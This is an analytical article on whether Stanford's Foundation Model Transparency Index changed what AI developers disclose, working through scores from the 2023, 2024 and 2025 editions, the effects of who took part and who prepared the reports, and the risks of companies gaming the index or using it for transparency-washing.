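# Do transparency indices change what AI companies disclose?

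## What a transparency index is and how it is meant to change companies

A transparency index is a published set of scores that compares how much organisations disclose, using the same criteria for each. It is a composite index, which combines many measurements into one number. The United Nations uses such an index to rank countries by human development, and the campaign group Transparency International uses one to rank them by perceived corruption. Since 2023, several groups have applied the method to companies that build AI.

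The longest-running example for AI is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the base for many products. The first edition included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and the average score went from 37 out of 100 to 58 and then to about 41. The researchers behind the index want to describe how much companies disclose and to get them to disclose more. The second aim assumes that the index influences companies, which is hard to check because scores can change for reasons that have little to do with what companies do.

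### How Stanford's index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) breaks transparency down into 100 indicators. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether a developer has made something public, and each yes earns one point. The indicators are equally weighted, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of service as for publishing how much computing power it used.

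The indicators fall into three groups. Thirty-two "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, the workers who label or write that data, computing power and energy. Thirty-three "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its size, capabilities, risks and the safeguards against those risks. Thirty-five "downstream" indicators cover distribution and use, such as usage policies, the protection of user data and the number of people affected. Since a company may have many models, the index scores each developer on its flagship, the most prominent or capable one.

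The first edition used only information that developers themselves had published by 15 September 2023. Two researchers independently scored each of the ten developers on every indicator, recording a source and a written justification for each score. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its provisional scores and had two weeks to object. Eight companies contested about nine scores each and gained 1.25 points on average.

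Later editions kept this procedure but changed where the information came from. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked every developer to prepare a report answering each indicator, and companies could include facts they had never published. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, seven companies prepared reports and the researchers compiled six more from public sources (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Agreement between the two scorers rose to 89.4%. Companies had a week to give a first response, and many then continued the discussion by email and video call.

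For example, a developer earns the point for the upstream indicator "compute usage" by disclosing the computation required to build the model. It must give a figure to one significant figure in a suitable unit, usually floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs), and make clear whether the figure covers a single training run or includes experiments and other steps. It does not have to break the total down by phase. OpenAI stated in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would give no details of training compute, so a scorer could not award the point on the basis of that report. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, met the definition in 2024 by reporting that it had trained its flagship model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, for a total of 8.2 × 10²³ operations.

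Writer also gave the total as 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days come to about 1.8 million. One of the figures may be wrong, or the chips may have been idle half the time. The indicator's definition includes no test of accuracy, so the mismatch doesn't affect whether Writer gets the point.

Indicators on related topics require different amounts of detail. A developer gets credit for "compute hardware" only if it discloses both the type and the number of chips. For "hardware owner", it only has to name a cloud provider or say that it owns its machines.

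The agreement rate gives a rough sense of how precise the total scores are. At 85%, two scorers who know the criteria well initially disagree on about 15 indicators per company. They resolve these disagreements before publication, but a gap of two or three points between companies, or between one year and the next, should not carry much weight.

### From a score to a disclosure

A theory of change describes the steps by which publishing scores is supposed to alter companies' behaviour. Stanford's researchers set one out in 2023 and extended it in 2024. It includes several distinct ways that scores could have this effect, and each implies something an outsider could look for.

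Reputation is the most obvious way an index could change companies. Bommasani and colleagues hope that companies will want to raise their scores once they appear side by side, and they expect the public to press companies on areas where they trail competitors. Companies can often catch up by disclosing what others already disclose. In the first edition, at least one developer earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators, and more than one did on 71. If competition drives disclosure, companies should gain most on indicators where their competitors already score, and low scorers should narrow the gap with the leaders.

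Competition between companies could also improve transparency only up to a point. In 2025 Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies try to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. A developer that reveals more about its model's risks than its competitors do could even draw scrutiny from regulators and investors.

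An index can also change companies by clarifying what to disclose. A company that wants to be more open still has to decide what to publish, and the indicators specify this down to the unit and level of precision. If an index works this way, new disclosures should closely follow the wording of the indicators, and companies should become no more open about subjects the index leaves out. A company that only wanted a higher score would disclose the same things, so this pattern can't distinguish between the two motives.

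The 2023 theory emphasizes employees. Bommasani and colleagues believe that some companies stay silent on certain subjects because nobody inside has considered whether to speak, and that teams working on ethics, safety and responsible AI could use the index as a checklist and a source of arguments. These teams need the help because, according to Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 paper, a disclosure may require the consent of lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives, and coordinating them was a key barrier, especially in large companies. If the index works through employees, disclosure should improve where silence was an oversight, for instance on how a company enforces its usage policy, but not where silence protects the company, as with training data that might expose it to copyright claims. Progress might also stall when the employees who push for it leave.

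Customers have more leverage than employees do. Some developers told the Stanford team in 2024 that they had taken part because customers were asking about the transparency of their products. Governments are also large customers, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government can set disclosure standards through its purchasing without raising the legal objection, common in the United States, that a direct mandate would compel speech. If customers use the index this way, the indicators or the reports themselves should appear in tenders and contracts. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses should also disclose more than companies that sell to consumers, although they might do so even without an index. Other developers said that they tell their customers much more than they can share publicly, so customer pressure might succeed completely without affecting a company's public score.

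The 2024 list of groups that could apply pressure includes investors, but without an explanation of how they would do so. Signs of investor pressure would include shareholder resolutions that cite the index, or funding terms that require disclosure. It is uncertain whether investors would encourage or discourage disclosure, given the earlier worry that they might punish a company for being the only one to describe its risks.

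Journalists covered the 2023 edition, but it is not easy to show that their coverage changed what companies disclose. For coverage to count as a cause, a company would have to publish something on a subject that reporters had singled out, reasonably soon afterwards, while disclosing nothing on subjects they had ignored.

Lawmakers can also use an index as a list of possible requirements with definitions already worked out. Bommasani and colleagues suggest, for example, that their definition of a disclosure about copyrighted data is more precise than the one the European Parliament adopted in its draft AI law. Evidence of this kind of influence would be an indicator that reappears in legal text, followed by a change in disclosure when the law takes effect. The change would reach every company the law covers, whether or not the index had scored it, so a study that compared scored with unscored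 companies would miss it.

### The action cycle

Research on older disclosure policies suggests that much of this depends on the audience. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analyses 18 policies, in the United States and internationally, of a type it calls targeted transparency, in which a government compels organisations to publish information for a specific purpose. It concludes that these policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. The information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. The book argues that a successful policy has to be accurate, stay ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and focus on what ordinary citizens need.

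Weil, Graham and Fung's group at Harvard, the Transparency Policy Project, describes how disclosure is meant to work as a two-step "action cycle". First, consumers, voters or other users learn new facts and change their behaviour. Then the organisations that disclosed the facts respond to that change in order to improve their competitive position. The cycle therefore depends on users reacting, and they tend to react only when the information becomes part of decisions they make every day. In *Targeting Transparency*, the three researchers give the example of calorie counts on menus, which the US health reform of 2010 required in order to get both diners and restaurants to help reduce obesity.

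Like the action cycle, Stanford's theory relies on customers. It also relies on employees and concrete targets, which differ from the cycle because a company could act on a checklist without any outsider reacting first. The index lacks the government mandate behind targeted transparency, so a developer can decline to answer and accept the lower score.

A transparency score measures how much a company has revealed, so it is one step further from anything a reader might care about than a calorie count, which measures a property of the food itself. Two cycles therefore have to run in sequence before conditions change. For data workers' pay, a poor score would first have to lead a company to publish its wages. Clients or the public would then have to read the figure and object, and the company would have to raise pay in response. The index measures only the first cycle, which ends when the company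 publishes the information.

It is also less obvious who would use a transparency score in an everyday decision. A person choosing a chatbot is unlikely to check whether its developer discloses energy use, but a procurement officer comparing suppliers or a civil servant drafting a rule might. If the action cycle is right, an index of AI developers should work mainly through professionals like these, and work best on the facts they need.

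### Objections and the authors' replies

The most common criticism of the index is that a company can disclose its practices without behaving well. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this themselves. A developer that admits to paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it would not. A developer can also earn the point for labour protections by reporting that it does not protect its workers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that their score does not measure responsibility, and that outsiders need this information before they can judge a company's conduct. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it supports the theory of change less well, because someone else still has to judge the companies and apply pressure. They acknowledge this when they advise policymakers that companies may disclose their effects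 on workers and the environment without changing what they do.

A company can also use openness to deflect scrutiny. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argues that large technology companies promote transparency and so draw attention away from questions about their power and policies, which she calls "transparency-washing." An index might make this easier by giving a company a respectable score to cite. Companies may also offer disclosure as an alternative to binding rules. Bommasani and colleagues concede both risks and say that transparency cannot replace substantive change. They still think disclosure may be the more appropriate form of regulation for many of their indicators while the industry is young. Stricter requirements could be hardest on small developers and on those that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They do not offer a way to tell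 transparency-washing from progress. One sign of washing would be companies citing their scores when they argue against regulation.

Developers may also game the index. The authors cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They foresee that a developer could gain points by stating that it does not share certain information and giving a reason, or by adding minor details on the easiest indicators. They also usually rounded half-points up, which makes this easier. From 2024, developers had a say in which of their models counted as the flagship, so they could put forward the best-documented one.

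In 2023, the team responded to concerns about gaming by saying that readers should consider the index alongside other measures. Two years later, it also tightened the criteria. Wan and colleagues explain that a developer could previously earn a point for a very broad description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities for which it specifically optimised the model. Stricter criteria make gaming harder, but they also make scores difficult to compare across years.

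Companies object that disclosure can give away trade secrets or create legal exposure. The Stanford team replies that disclosing something is unlikely to do serious damage if a competitor already discloses it. This argument is somewhat convincing for routine matters such as usage policies, but less so for training data and computing power, because the developers that publish those details may have the least to lose.

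Critics of composite indices also complain that one number hides too much, and the authors largely agree. Someone has to choose the indicators and their weights, and yes-or-no scoring gives a full account the same score as a barely adequate one. To address this, they divide complex subjects into narrow questions and publish every score with its justification, so that readers can ignore the total and look up the item that interests them.

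### What would count as evidence

A higher average does not by itself show that any company has become more open. Wan and colleagues list several other explanations for their results, and the average can change for five reasons.

A company's score may change between editions because the company changed its practice, which is the index's intended effect, or because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition were identical to the previous year's, so a company could keep publishing the same things and receive a different score.

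The average score can also change because the set of companies changes, which is called a composition effect. In a group of ten, replacing a developer that scores 20 with one that scores 70 raises the average by five points, even though no company has disclosed more.

The reporting method matters because researchers searching the web will overlook some documents, whereas a company filling in a report knows where everything is. Switching from web searches to company reports will raise scores even if companies reveal nothing new. Finally, a company's flagship model may change between editions. Mistral, a French developer, lost the point for open weights because it entered the 2024 edition with an open-weight model and the 2025 edition with a closed one.

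Comparing the same companies on the same indicators removes some of this. It also helps to separate out facts that a developer had not made public before the scoring process began, because a better search cannot produce those. When such a fact first appears in a report that the company wrote for the index, the index very probably prompted the disclosure. But the company might have published the fact soon anyway, and a disclosure that never recurs in the documentation of later models is not much of a change in practice.

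The response period allows a similar comparison over a few weeks in which the company, the indicators and the model stay the same. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and Wan and colleagues report that this raised scores by 9.71 points on average. Engaging with the researchers therefore raises scores, though part of the gain comes from clearing up misunderstandings and part from facts that are new to the public.

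None of this shows what would have happened without an index. Companies might have disclosed more anyway because of new laws, customer demands or a change of fashion in the industry. The usual remedy is to compare them with similar companies that the index did not score. Suppose that scored companies rise from 40 to 55 points over a year, while unscored ones, measured afterwards from archived documents, rise from 40 to 50. The general trend then accounts for ten points of the scored companies' increase, and the scoring for at most five. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the unscored companies did not react to the index too.

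Bommasani and colleagues tried something close to this in 2024, borrowing the idea from audits of face recognition systems. They compared the eight developers that the index had scored before with six that it had not. The newcomers averaged 57.5, about one point less than the other eight. If being scored in 2023 had been the main reason for the rise in scores, the newcomers should have scored much lower, so at first sight the result counts against a direct effect of public scoring.

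The test is weak evidence either way, though. The newcomers had been able to read the indicators for months, and they prepared the same kind of report as everyone else. They had also agreed to take part, while five of the 19 developers the researchers approached did not supply reports. These volunteers were probably more open than average from the start. Companies seldom say why they change their disclosures, so it is hard to settle the matter by asking them.

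A separate problem is that low scorers tend to rise even if they don't change their behaviour, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A score reflects both lasting traits of the company and that year's luck, such as which model was the flagship or whether a scorer found the right web page. Companies at the bottom of a ranking have, on average, had worse luck than the rest. Their luck is likely to be closer to average next time, which raises their scores.

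A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean can explain only a small part of the gains in 2024. If 80% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between companies and 20% reflects luck, a company's expected second score is four-fifths as far from the average as its first. In 2023 Amazon scored 12, which was 25 points below the average of 37. It could therefore expect to be 20 points below the average the next time, with a score of about 17, without doing anything. Its score actually rose by 29 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that started on 25, gained 50 points, of which regression to the mean would account for two or three. Regression to the mean should also have lowered the leaders' scores that year, yet all eight returning developers improved.

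Large improvements among the worst performers do not show that rankings work. Luck alone would produce that pattern, because companies that scored low partly through bad luck would tend to score higher the next time. A company with few points also still has all the easy ones left to earn. A comparison group guards against this error only if its members started from equally low scores.

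## Stanford's index from 2023 to 2024: the average score rises from 37 to 58

In October 2023, scores averaged 37 points, ranging from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta. Amazon, AI21 Labs and Inflection earned none of the 32 upstream points.

In May 2024 Bommasani and colleagues published scores for 14 developers. The scores averaged 57.93 and ranged from 33 to 85. The highest went to StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode. BigCode is a research collaboration supported by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Ninety-six of the indicators were now met by at least one company, up from 82.

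The researchers kept all 100 indicators and the standard for meeting each one, but used reports prepared by the companies instead of searching the web themselves. They wrote to the leaders of 19 companies between December 2023 and January 2024. Fourteen sent reports in February, and in April some disclosed more information while contesting their provisional scores. Each company approved the final text of its report before publication.

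### How much of the increase was new information

The published reports mark every answer that a company had not made public before the second round began. There were 233 of these, an average of 16.6 per company. Some were too vague to earn a point, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score. The average company therefore earned about 43.7 points from information that was already public.

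New information thus accounts for about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), its announcement of the results, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) attributed the increases to companies disclosing new information through the index. That doesn't explain the 6.7 points between 37 and 43.7. Companies may have become more open on their own between the two editions, but other things changed too.

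Part of the rise came from a change in which companies were scored. Cohere and Inflection declined to take part in 2024. The eight companies that returned gained 19 points on average and finished at about 58, so they must have started at about 39, and the two that left must have averaged about 28. Leaving those two out raises the 2023 average by two points without any company disclosing more.

Five of the eight returning companies also entered a different model. Google moved from PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic from Claude 2 to Claude 3. Hugging Face's 32-point gain is the difference between two separate projects, BLOOMZ and StarCoder, which came from different research collaborations. New models also explain some losses. On its results page, Stanford CRFM (2024) notes minor regressions in some areas. Google, Anthropic and Stability AI were the only returning companies whose scores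 fell in any of the 13 largest groups of indicators, and all three had changed models. Companies have to start their documentation again with each new model, so a score can rise or fall without any change in company policy.

The 2023 searches had also missed some documents. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert et al., 2023) gives several examples from BLOOMZ. The index marked the owner of the project's computing hardware as undisclosed, although a paper linked at the start of the model's documentation gave this information. Lambert et al. rescored BLOOMZ at 87%, compared with 53% in the index. If they are right, Hugging Face was no more open in 2024, when it scored 85, than in 2023.

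That is probably too strong. All four critics had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, and part of their correction concerns what should count. For instance, they argue that an open licence already sets out who may use a model and how, which they say was worth at least seven points. But the missed documents are a problem for the comparison, and Bommasani and colleagues give the risk of missing information as a reason for switching to company reports. The switch could also lower scores, because in 2023 the researchers sometimes found evidence for a point in documents that the company did not think qualified, while in 2024 they accepted that a company that reported nothing for a point had nothing to report.

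Three companies entered the same model both times, which makes their scores easier to compare. One of them, OpenAI, scored 48 and then 49 with GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the published report on the model, shows that the company left most of its answers blank and that the scorers relied on documents from 2023. Since the same model and nearly the same documents produced nearly the same score, the scorers' standards probably didn't change much.

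AI21 Labs also entered the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years, and its score rose from 25 to 75. New information earned roughly half of the 75 points. Facts that were already public earned the rest, about 37 points, which is about 12 more than in 2023. Either the first search missed the facts behind those extra points or AI21 Labs published them during the autumn. The data don't show which, and the same uncertainty applies to whatever part of the 6.7 points the change of companies doesn't explain.

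### What companies disclosed

Progress varied widely by subject. The table gives the share of available points that companies earned in seven areas, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

| Area | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 17% | 51% |
| Data labour | 17% | 50% |
| Rules for model behaviour | 23% | 69% |
| Usage policy | 44% | 57% |
| Training data | 20% | 34% |
| Effects on society | 11% | 15% |
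| Access to training data | 20% | 7% |

The seven indicators on computing power include the hardware, energy and carbon emissions involved in building a model. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computation they had used, four disclosed how long development took, and four disclosed how much energy it consumed. Three named the type and number of their chips, three named the owner of the hardware, and two gave carbon emissions. These 22 disclosures earned at most 22 of the 98 available points, so they explain at most about 22 of the 34 percentage points by which the score for computing power rose. The rest of the increase came from facts that were already public.

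The gains in this area were also concentrated. Among the returning companies, AI21 Labs and Hugging Face each gained six of the seven points, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI gained none.

AI21 Labs changed the most. During the process it released its first model card (a standard document describing a model and its limits) for Jurassic-2. The company's report, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs*, also contains much that the company had never published, including that it trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) over eight weeks, using 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. At least 17 of its points in the upstream section, where it had scored zero a few months earlier, came from newly disclosed facts.

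Some of these points were easy to get. AI21 Labs earned three by answering that it did not augment its data (add to it, for example with synthetic text), did not filter out harmful data and involved no third parties. The rules allow these answers, and a customer might well want to know that nobody had filtered the data. But elsewhere in the same report, the company said that outside organisations worked on filtering and augmenting its data, which earned another point even though it seems to contradict the other answers. The scorers were also lenient about precision, accepting a range of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for energy use when the rules require a figure to one significant digit.

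A single fact can count several times in the data labour indicators. BigCode, Microsoft and Mistral stated that they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. Under the scoring rules, a company with no such workers also gets the points for disclosing workers' wages, employer, location and protections. The published percentages imply that all three companies earned the full seven points for data labour. Without these companies, the average falls from 50% to 36%. The figure of 16.6 new disclosures per company therefore counts indicators, which outnumber the separate facts disclosed.

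Companies that used outside workers, or didn't say whether they did, made less progress. Stability AI was the only one to both acknowledge using them and disclose what it paid. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, reported that it employed all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labour law.

Scores on policies rose a lot, but the points were easy to earn. A company can get most of them by stating whether it restricts what users and the model may do and how it enforces the restrictions. Amazon, for example, explained how its rules for users fit together with its rules for the model. Such statements are somewhat useful to outside researchers, who can test a model with less legal risk when they know what its developer forbids.

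The apparent retreat in access to training data is based on very few points. Two indicators measure whether outsiders can search the data or obtain it directly. In 2023, ten companies earned four of a possible 20 points. In 2024, fourteen companies earned two of a possible 28, both of which went to StarCoder. The four points in 2023 most likely went to Hugging Face and Stability AI, which Bommasani and colleagues identified that year as the two companies releasing both their models and their data. In 2024, Stability AI entered a newer model and earned neither point.

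The drop from 20% to 7% probably reflects one company changing its flagship model and the arrival of newcomers that had never shared their data, so it isn't evidence that developers in general were closing access. The low level matters more than the fall, because after two editions almost no company let outsiders examine its model's training data.

Within each subject, companies tended to answer the easier questions. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks and eight gave examples. Only five published tests for unintended harms such as bias, and four for deliberate misuse. No company met the four indicators covering which industries, people and countries the models affected and how people used them.

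### What companies withheld, and why

When the researchers discussed provisional scores with companies, they heard why the companies had left indicators blank. In some cases, Bommasani and colleagues report, a company had the information but did not want to release it. Companies usually cited legal exposure for withholding information about training data, and trade secrets for withholding details of the model. OpenAI had already cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details in its technical report on GPT-4, and the scorers repeatedly quote that passage to explain OpenAI's zeros.

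Other companies pointed to outside constraints. AI21 Labs wrote that it had looked into the protections for its data workers, but that its contracts did not allow it to publish them. It offered to show them to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. Aleph Alpha said that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it could not give anyone access. It still described the data, and was one of only three companies to earn six or more of the ten points on that subject.

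Sometimes the company did not have the information, because producing it would have been costly or because somebody else held it. Cloud providers, for example, know how much energy a training run uses, and the businesses that build products on a model know who their users are. Developers generally don't find out how people use their models unless those businesses monitor use and report back.

A public ranking can make withholding information more embarrassing, which might persuade a reluctant company to disclose it. It has much less effect on a company that doesn't have the information. This may be partly why the indicators on affected industries and countries stayed at zero while those on computing power improved. Companies can sometimes overcome the obstacle, though. Four produced new energy figures, and AI21 Labs could negotiate different terms with its next data supplier.

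These explanations come from the companies themselves, which have a reason to present unwillingness as inability. Companies also received some zeros because the indicator didn't fit their business. Several companies asked the researchers to mark certain indicators as not applicable, but the yes-or-no scoring had no such option.

### Whether the index caused the disclosures

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement, in combination with other pressures. This is a fair claim at least for the new information, which companies wrote in response to the researchers' own questionnaire. Looking back a year later, Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal processes to respond. Companies could also gain a reputational reward, and AI21 Labs advertised its result in a post titled *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University transparency index*.

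The main alternative explanation is government pressure. In July and September 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, and the White House and the G7 group of large economies both called on developers to publish transparency reports. This pressure might explain some of the disclosures, but it doesn't explain the biggest ones well. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half their points from new information, and none of them had joined either round of White House commitments.

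It is harder to say whether companies disclosed more because their 2023 scores embarrassed them or simply because they were asked for a report. The six newcomers, which had no 2023 scores, averaged only about a point less than the returning companies. This suggests that the request mattered more, although the newcomers had volunteered and could read the indicators beforehand.

The mix of models may also distort the comparison, because developers of open-weight models tend to score higher. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues count four of the six newcomers as open-weight developers, but their list of models shows three (Adept, Microsoft and Mistral). The median open-weight developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one, and three of the eight returning companies also had open-weight models. On either count, the difference in mix would favour the newcomers by only one or two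 points. Adjusting for it leaves them two or three points behind the returning companies, a small gap compared with the 19 points that those companies gained.

Aleph Alpha and Writer, two of the newcomers, had never received a score, yet about half of their points came from new information in their reports. A company therefore did not need an earlier score to disclose this much.

The 2023 scores also had little time to influence companies on their own. They came out in October, and the researchers began asking companies for reports in December. Anything a company published in response during those two months would count as already public in the 2024 edition, and so would be part of the unexplained 6.7 points. A later response could not be distinguished from the effect of filling in a report.

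Taking part didn't guarantee disclosure either. OpenAI took part, but its only change was to confirm that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and that it could not detect text from GPT-4. The eight returning companies gained 19 points on average, but AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon account for nearly three-quarters of the total gain. The other five gained about eight points each. Requests seem to produce a lot of information from companies that are willing to answer but haven't got round to it, and very little from companies that have already decided what to keep private.

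Cohere, Inflection, 01.AI, Databricks and xAI declined to take part. If all five had scored 28, the average that Cohere and Inflection had in 2023, the mean for all 19 companies would have been about 50 instead of 58. Part of the published rise therefore depends on leaving out the companies that refused. Having an earlier score made little difference to whether a company took part. Eight of the ten companies from the first edition did, and so did six of the nine that the researchers approached for the first time.

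The public ranking may also have mattered. Companies may have answered 100 questions from a group of academics only because they expected the answers to appear beside their competitors'. Newcomers had seen the press coverage of the first edition and could guess how a blank report would look. Separating the effect of the ranking from that of the questionnaire would require sending the same questions to similar companies and promising some of them that they would not be scored, which nobody has tried with AI developers.

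Companies may also stop disclosing information that they once gave on request. AI21 Labs prepared another report for the 2025 edition, when the average score fell back to about 41, but left out the figures for computation, energy and carbon emissions that it had included before.

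## Stanford's index in 2025: the average score falls by 17 points

Stanford published the third edition of its index on 9 December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average score was 40.69 points, down from 57.93 in May 2024, and the median fell further, from 57 to 35. IBM came top with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each.

The average does not describe a typical company, because no company scored between 46 and 66. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, scored between 26 and 46, and the remaining three scored 18 or less.

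Scores fell in all three parts of the index. Companies' share of the points fell from 46% to 27% in the upstream part, from 61% to 46% in the model part, and from 65% to 49% in the downstream part.

Most of the 17-point fall can be traced to changes in measurement, although there are also signs that some companies disclosed less. The researchers had replaced most of the indicators, scored a different set of companies and compiled six of the 13 reports themselves. All nine companies returning from 2024 also entered a new flagship model.

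### The new indicators

The Stanford team kept all 100 indicators in 2024 so that readers could compare the results directly with those of 2023. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that the United Nations had revised its Human Development Index several times, which complicates comparisons between editions. By 2025 the team thought the original indicators missed too much of what had happened in AI since 2023. Of the 100 indicators in the new edition, nine are unchanged, 36 are adapted from old ones and 55 are new.

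Many of the new indicators cover subjects that mattered less in 2023, such as synthetic data (training data that AI models generate) and the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. Others cover the company itself, including what its model cost to build, how it organises the staff who build it and how it protects whistleblowers. A company that published only what it had published in 2024 would earn no points on these indicators.

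Some of the adapted indicators are harder to meet. Earlier editions were unclear about what made a test of a model reproducible. A company must now release the code and prompts it used, and only AI21 Labs and IBM did so for their tests of capabilities.

Other indicators became easier. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, instead of all of them. It can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, if it says so and names the organisation that does. For example, a company that rents its computers can get credit for energy use by explaining that only the cloud provider knows the figure. This rule responds to a complaint companies made in 2024, but ten of the 13 companies still earned nothing for energy, carbon emissions or water.

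It is unclear how these changes affected scores overall. IBM met 95 of the 2025 indicators, while the top scorer in 2024 met 85 of that year's, so high scores are still possible. But the 2025 set could be much harder for an ordinary company. Separate averages for the unchanged, adapted and new indicators would help to answer this, but Wan and colleagues do not give them.

Companies also had less time to get used to the indicators. The earlier indicators had been public for four months when companies sent their reports in February 2024. In 2025 the new indicators were still under review in April, and companies then had four weeks to prepare their reports, with extensions of up to two weeks.

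On the other hand, the researchers for the first time gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator. IBM followed the format of the examples in almost all its answers, as one would expect if companies use an index as a checklist. The examples probably raised the scores of companies that were willing to follow them.

### Fewer companies take part

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted prepared reports. In 2025 only seven of 23 did, so the participation rate fell from 74% to 30%. The seven were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer (Stanford CRFM, 2025). All of them had also prepared reports the year before.

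The researchers chose six companies for their importance and compiled reports on them, since these companies had not supplied their own. Anthropic and Mistral had prepared reports in 2024, and xAI had declined to. Midjourney and two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were new to the index. Ten more companies received no score. Seven declined (01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia), and Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply. Wan and colleagues do not name the tenth.

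Companies gave various reasons for declining. One said that it was not an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

The drop from 74% to 30% exaggerates how much less willing companies became to report, because the researchers approached a different set of companies each year. Fourteen of the companies named in 2025 had also received a request in 2024. Eleven of those 14 prepared a report in 2024 and seven did in 2025, a fall from 79% to 50%. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI stopped, and the three that had refused in 2024 refused again.

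The rest of the drop comes from companies that the researchers had not approached before. Six of the nine new companies prepared reports in 2024, but none of the eight new ones did in 2025. The most open developers had probably already joined, so the researchers may have run out of willing companies. Four of the eight are Chinese and may have cared less about their standing in an American index.

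### Where the 17 points went

Wan and colleagues do not divide the fall among its causes. The breakdown that follows is simple arithmetic on the published scores.

Five companies left the index after 2024: Adept, Aleph Alpha, BigCode, Microsoft and Stability AI. They had averaged 62.6 points. Without them, the 2024 average would have been 55.3 instead of 57.9, so their departure accounts for 2.6 points of the fall.

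The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55.3 to 49.2, which accounts for another 6.1 points. The four companies that entered in 2025 averaged 21.5. Including them lowers the 2025 average from 49.2 to 40.7, which accounts for the last 8.5 points.

Changes in the set of companies, a composition effect, therefore explain 11 of the 17 points.

Most of the remaining 6.1 points come from Anthropic and Mistral, which no longer prepared their own reports. Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic lost 5, which lowered the average across the nine companies by 4.7 points. The seven companies that prepared reports in both years lost 13 points in total, which lowered the average by 1.4 points, less than a tenth of the published fall.

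The table shows how much the result depends on which companies one compares.

| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Seven that prepared reports in both years | – | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Six scored in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

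The mean score of the seven companies in the third row fell by only two points because gains by two companies offset most of the losses by the other five. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost a total of 60. The median for the seven fell from 56 to 41.

The median is the middle company's score, so it isn't affected by how far ahead the leaders are. In 2024 the seven companies' scores were spread fairly evenly between 41 and 75. By 2025 three companies scored 66 or more and four scored 41 or less, so the median was the highest score in the lower group. The mean is a fair measure of how much the seven disclosed in total, but the median better reflects what happened to a typical company, whose score fell. The median change was a loss of six points, both among these seven and among all nine returning companies.

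A six-point loss is larger than the two or three points that disagreement between scorers might explain, but it is small for a year in which the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators.

The average also depends on how companies that refused are treated. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that sent reports. Under the same rule, the 2025 average would have been 54.1, less than four points below the 2024 average. Including important companies that refuse gives a better picture of the industry, but then the 2024 average should include them too. If the five companies that refused in 2024 had been given low scores, that year's average would have been about 50, and the fall to 41 would have been about nine points. The fall might be larger if the 2025 average had also included the ten unscored companies, most of which would probably have scored low.

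### The effect of who prepares the report

Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can include unpublished facts in its report that researchers could not find. Companies that decline to prepare a report may also be more secretive in general.

There is evidence for both. On 59% of the upstream indicators, the only companies to earn a point were ones that had prepared their own reports. The same was true of 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Companies rarely disclose their internal organisation, for instance, until somebody asks about it. Some of this pattern is due to IBM, which earned all 34 upstream points, including several that no other company earned.

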